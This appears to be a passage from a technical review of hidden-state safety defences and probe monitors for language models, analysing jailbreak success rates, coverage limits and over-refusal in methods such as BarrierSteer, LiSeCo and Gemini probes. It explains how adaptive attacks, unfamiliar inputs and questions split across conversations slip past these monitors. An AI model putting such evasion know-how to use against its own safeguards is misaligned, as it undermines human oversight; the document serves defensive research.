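|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ActorAttack | 42.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, Crescendo | 45.0% | 36.0% | 18.0% |
| Attack success, Opposite-day | 40.5% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 66.0% | 64.5% | 46.7% |

The barrier also works on models that supplied none of its training data. With the stricter margin, it cut ActorAttack's success on GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5% and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and scored the results; BarrierSteer's tests also used a single judge for both.

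Raising the margin from 0 to 0.001, on a score that ranges from $-1$ to $1$, reduced the model's correct answers on MMLU by more than a quarter. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter blocked general-knowledge questions asked without any surrounding conversation. Many such questions must therefore score within 0.001 of the boundary, so the filter can allow almost no margin for the predictor's errors without blocking harmless questions.

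*One Turn Too Late* describes a defence that does take the response into account. Before delivering a reply, it checks whether that reply would make the whole conversation sufficient for a harmful act. It aims to find the earliest turn at which this happens, which in effect means finding the bad prefix of the dialogue.

All of these defences reset when the user opens a new conversation. In Hu and colleagues' barrier, for example, the summary returns to zero. To connect the two salary questions across conversations, the provider would need to keep a record for each user, so *LLM Censorship* recommends treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. Even then, two people with separate accounts could ask one question each and compare the answers.

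## Whether the training data cover what is unsafe

A defence that tracked every user across conversations would still need a classifier trained on examples of harm. Those examples can include only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of or come across. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer has this limitation. If its training data lack some harmful behaviour, its barriers may miss the hidden states associated with that behaviour.

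### From samples to a region

Control engineers have worked out when a finite set of samples is enough to prove a claim about the states between them. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a barrier function from recordings of safe behaviour, such as careful driving, and prove that it is valid throughout a region around the recorded states.

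Their construction treats everything far from the recordings as off limits. They draw a small ball around each recorded state, and the system may move only within these balls. A thin layer around them serves as a fence. The engineers sample points throughout the fence, on a grid or at random, and train the barrier $b$ to be at most $-\gamma$ at each one. Suppose that every point of the fence lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a sample, and that $b$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then for any point $x$ in the fence, with nearest sample $x_i$,

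$$b(x) \;\le\; b(x_i) + L\varepsilon \;\le\; -\gamma + L\varepsilon,$$

which is negative whenever $\varepsilon < \gamma/L$. The faster $b$ can change, the closer together the samples must be. Similar arguments show that $b$ is positive near the recorded states, except those too close to the fence, and that the barrier condition holds throughout the region.

In Robey and colleagues' example with two variables, $\gamma$ was 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.033, so $L$ had to stay below about 9. They calculated how fast $b$ changed at the samples and confirmed that the conditions held. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) deals with systems that combine continuous motion with jumps, and also requires "sufficiently dense" data.

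This proof relies on a formula for the real safe set. In one of the paper's examples, two aircraft must stay at least 0.5 units apart, so anyone can check whether a state is safe and make the balls small enough to contain only safe states. Nobody has such a formula for hidden states. With dense enough samples, an engineer could prove that $b$ is positive near the hidden state of a safe text, but not that every text whose hidden state lies nearby is safe.

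The labels can also conflict with the limit on $L$. If $b$ must be at least 0.1 at safe samples and at most $-0.3$ at unsafe ones, and $L$ is 9, samples with opposite labels must be at least 0.044 apart. When a safe and an unsafe response begin with the same words, BarrierSteer's training data contain identical states with opposite labels. The distance between them is zero, so no value of $L$ satisfies both conditions.

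Robey and colleagues note that computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and that a simple upper bound is very loose. An engineer who uses this bound needs many more samples.

The language-model methods also treat unfamiliar states differently. LiSeCo's safe half-space extends without limit in most directions, and BarrierSteer's training loss depends on the barriers' values only at labelled states. A state unlike any in the data therefore counts as safe or unsafe depending on which side of the boundary it happens to be on. An engineer could instead count only familiar states as safe, but then every unfamiliar request would count as unsafe, and people use chatbots largely for requests that nobody has written before.

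### How many samples a region needs

Robey and colleagues estimate that a region of diameter $r$ in $d$ dimensions needs on the order of $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ samples. Comparing volumes gives a firm minimum. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has $0.5^d$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least $2^d$ of the smaller ones, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Llama2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the minimum is $2^{4096}$, which has more than 1,200 digits.

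BarrierSteer's training set for this model has about 2.75 million token states. To cover a ball of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, each state would have to represent every point within a distance of at least 0.996. The samples would then give almost no information about where in the ball the boundary lies.

The best reply is that real text doesn't produce states throughout the ball. Grammatical answers to questions are a small fraction of possible strings, and their hidden states may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. Only that surface would need covering. Robey and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose demonstrations are confined to a small part of the space. But the surface would need to have very few dimensions. Even perfectly spaced, 2.75 million samples can cover a unit ball at radius 0.5 in at most 21 dimensions, and at radius 0.1 in at most six. BarrierSteer's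 samples are far from perfectly spaced, because neighbouring tokens in a response tend to have similar states.

Uehara and colleagues offer some evidence that the boundary itself is simple. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. With these features, two flat boundaries per category worked best for 12 of the 14 categories of harm on Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct. They call this suggestive evidence that safety boundaries can be described in few dimensions.

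If the true boundary is two flat planes, a modest number of examples can locate it without covering the space. But the tests used only data like the training data, and an unfamiliar kind of harmful text could fall on either side of planes that separate familiar harmful texts from familiar harmless ones. The argument that hidden states lie near a low-dimensional surface also covers only ordinary text. A corrected state, or one produced by gibberish that an attacker has optimised, may not lie near that surface.

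### What a test without failures proves

A statistical guarantee avoids the problem of dimensions by giving up on covering every state. One such guarantee is the limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after $n$ independent cases without a failure. For 80 cases the exact limit is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/80} \approx 3.7\%,$$

because a defence with a higher failure rate would pass all 80 less than 5% of the time.

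The limit applies only to new cases from the same source as the 80. Suppose 10% of requests in actual use come from another source that the test did not cover. The defence could fail on all of those requests, so the limit for all requests rises to $0.9 \times 3.7\% + 10\% \approx 13.3\%$.

A test can also miss a category of request that its source contains. If one request in 100 belongs to a category on which the defence always fails, there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 cases belongs to it.

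### Spanish on unfamiliar text

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained LiSeCo's probes for the language task on about 2,000 English and Spanish sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks. To test LiSeCo on unfamiliar text, they then steered the models towards Spanish on 100 English texts from each of three new sources. The table gives the average probability that the continuation was Spanish.

| Source of the prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
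|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The guarantee about hidden states held in all twelve cases, since it doesn't depend on the prompt. For Llama and Mistral, the safety of the text closely matched that of the hidden states, even on poems and speeches that don't look much like the training sentences. For Gemma, this match mostly failed on code.

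Some of these drops may be smaller than they look. Half the prompts in the test on familiar text seem to have been in Spanish, and those hardly need steering. If Gemma continued all of them in Spanish, it averaged only about 0.83 on the English half, so poems were no harder for it than familiar English text. The scores for code may also be too low for every model, because programming languages use English keywords, and Cheng and Amo Alonso found that the steered models wrote their code comments in Spanish. Neither the Spanish prompts nor the English keywords explain Gemma's result on the parliamentary proceedings.

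Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. This may be because the training data contained only English and Spanish. A probe can separate those two by detecting what is distinctive about English, which puts every other language on the "Spanish" side of its boundary. A safety probe trained to separate harmful texts from harmless ones could fail in the same way, classifying a new kind of harm as safe because it doesn't resemble the harms in the training data.

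Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that the training data must represent the domain of use well. A far smaller toxicity training set worked almost as well, so the variety of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

### Behaviours that were not in the training data

HarmBench lists 400 specific harmful behaviours that prompts try to get from a model. Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on 320 of them and tested it on the other 80. They also trained and tested SaP on this split, and it did much worse than Chen and colleagues had reported in the original SaP paper. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the split, because some earlier tests included behaviours from the training data. The table compares average attack success rates.

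| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, original SaP paper | 7.0% | 50.2% | 18.5% |
| SaP, original SaP paper | 0.05% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| No defence, 80 new behaviours | 6.1% | 51.2% | 23.9% |
| SaP, 80 new behaviours | 6.9% | 23.9% | 5.4% |

On Llama2-7B, SaP prevented nearly every harmful answer in the original evaluation but none in the new one. If the split is responsible, the polytope had mostly learned to recognise particular behaviours. The split may not be the cause, though, because the original averages cover eight attacks and the new ones nine, and Tran and colleagues had to set up SaP, a rival's method, themselves. They tried five penalty weights for SaP on Gemma-2-9B, and its success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%, so a poorly chosen penalty weight probably isn't the cause.

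BarrierSteer did far better on the same 80 behaviours, with an average attack success rate below 1.3% on every model. This is good evidence that its barriers work on behaviours they were not trained on. However, training and testing used the same nine attack methods, so the test did not cover new ones.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. The rate for Ministral-8B has a standard deviation of 1.86 percentage points over five runs, and most of that variation comes from one attack, AutoDAN, whose rate averages 6.50% with a standard deviation of 14.53 points. Since rates can't be negative, five runs can have that average and standard deviation only if four are at zero and the fifth is at 32.5%. So four sets of barriers stopped AutoDAN completely, while the fifth, trained for the same task with the same method, let through about a third of its prompts. Testing only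 one of those four would have missed this failure.

### Attacks made for the defended model

The training data included the other nine attacks but not Adaptive Attack, which tailors its prompts to the defended model. Inputs optimised this way can make a probe classify harmful processing as safe. The table gives BarrierSteer's results in percent, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive Attack, main result | Adaptive Attack, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Adaptive Attack, no defence |
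|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 53.00 ± 23.00 | 73.00 ± 1.10 | 70.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.83 ± 1.86 | 19.60 ± 2.61 | 61.33 ± 11.02 | 74.00 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.28 ± 2.17 | 1.60 ± 0.89 | 18.67 ± 14.47 | 72.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.66 ± 0.47 | 24.80 ± 1.79 | 24.80 ± 1.79 | 62.00 |

Tran and colleagues say they used a steering strength of $\alpha = 0.01$ for their main results. But according to their appendix, only the Qwen2-1.5B figures come from that setting. The other three models' figures match $\alpha = 0.1$ in every column. At 0.01, BarrierSteer gives Gemma no protection against Adaptive Attack and gives Ministral only a little.

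A value of 0.1 also doesn't suit every model. On Qwen2-1.5B, it lowers the adaptive rate further, to 12.67%, but the model then refuses 60% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 29% at 0.01.

Stronger corrections eventually bring Adaptive Attack's success rate below 10% on Ministral, Llama and Qwen. On Gemma the rate stays between 53% and 73% at all seven strengths from 0.001 to 1, while the standard attacks fail completely at every strength from 0.01 up. So corrections evidently change Gemma's answers when the barrier triggers them. Adaptive Attack most likely still succeeds because it finds prompts whose states the barrier accepts. Those states are never corrected, so steering strength doesn't affect them. Later layers could also contribute to the failures.

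It is harder to say how much missing training data and the search against the defence each contribute to the gap between 0% and 53%. To separate them, one could train the barriers on eight of the standard attacks and test them on the ninth. A high success rate for the ninth attack would suggest poor coverage, because its prompts were not made for the defended model. If the rate stayed near zero, the search would be the more likely cause, and adding more kinds of prompts to the training set would probably help less.

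### From one category of harm to another

Tran and colleagues don't expect a barrier trained on one kind of harm to stop every other kind. They propose training a new barrier when someone identifies a new kind, and adding it to the existing ones. They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B with WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts in 14 risk categories. For each category, they trained one barrier on 320 prompts and set aside 80 for testing, for a total of 1,120 test prompts.

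Without a defence, 22.77% of the answers were harmful. With a single barrier, trained on one of the 14 categories of harm, the average was 4.74%. The test prompts came from all 14 categories, and a barrier that stopped harm only in its own category would have lowered the rate to only about 21%, so the barriers also reduced harm in categories they were not trained on. The rate ranged from 2.95% with the barrier trained on defamation to 6.61% with the one trained on toxic language. Combining all 14 barriers reduced it to 0.86%, or to 2.89% with linear probes in place of the neural networks.

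These results come from a very strong setting, $\alpha = 1$. In the HarmBench tests, the same model at that setting refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. The category results include only the share of harmful answers. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore occur because the model refuses almost any prompt or garbles its answer, rather than because the barriers detect unfamiliar harm.

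The result for the combined barriers has a further complication, in the formula that merges them:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{k=1}^{14} e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how smooth the result is. If all 14 barriers have the same value $b$, the formula gives $B = b - (\ln 14)/\kappa$, an offset that a single barrier doesn't have. At $\kappa = 100$, the value in the HarmBench tests, $B$ is only 0.03 below $b$. The category test used $\kappa = 0.01$, which puts $B$ about 264 below $b$. Unless the barriers' own values are in the hundreds, the method then treats a slight violation as an enormous one and pushes the state much further than it needs to.

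The improvement from 4.74% to 0.86% could therefore come from stronger corrections as well as from wider coverage. Tran and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a small $\kappa$ lets more barriers influence the correction. The harmful rate did depend heavily on $\kappa$, and at $\kappa = 5$ it was 9.02%, higher than the average for single barriers.

A version of the method that enforces all 14 barriers separately avoids the offset, and it reached 1.82%. This result is better evidence that adding barriers widens the coverage, but adding them still helps only with kinds of harm that someone has already identified and collected examples of.

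### Probes that only detect

A probe's accuracy as a detector can depend heavily on where the test data come from. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detect malicious prompts. They were right more than 98% of the time on data like their training data, for every model and dataset tested. Their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, in some cases to nearly zero.

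Guessing at random would get about half the answers right, so an accuracy near zero means the probe was consistently wrong. On a test set of only malicious prompts, for instance, it would have accepted almost all of them. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a prompt harmful. Validation on data similar to the training data can't reveal this, because the patterns occur alongside harm in those data.

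Google DeepMind had the same problem when it built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers changed how the probes combine their scores.

Many probes average their scores over all tokens, giving suspicious tokens more weight. In an example where each token's weight is the exponential of its score, a 200-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens that score 3 and 180 harmless ones that score $-4$ has an average of 2.9. If the same 20 tokens appear among 100,000 harmless ones, they get only 18% of the weight, and the average falls to $-2.7$. The new design, MultiMax, uses the highest score instead of an average, so the harmless tokens can't dilute it. With one set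 of scores, it would return 3 for both prompts.

LiSeCo and BarrierSteer check each token separately, so dilution isn't a problem for them either. But checking tokens separately addresses only one known difference between training and use. The Gemini researchers found that broad generalisation also required varied training data, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved. Probes trained from different random starting values also varied a lot, so the researchers trained many and selected the best.

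The resulting probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes of this kind into use. A combined system did better still, using the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sending the rest, about 8% of cases, to the larger model. This helps with unfamiliar prompts that leave the probe uncertain, but an unfamiliar attack that gets a very low score is never sent to the larger model.

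The paper also reports that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. These probes had more varied training data than BarrierSteer's barriers, including attacks spread over several turns. Wider coverage alone may therefore not stop an attacker who searches for what the probe misses.
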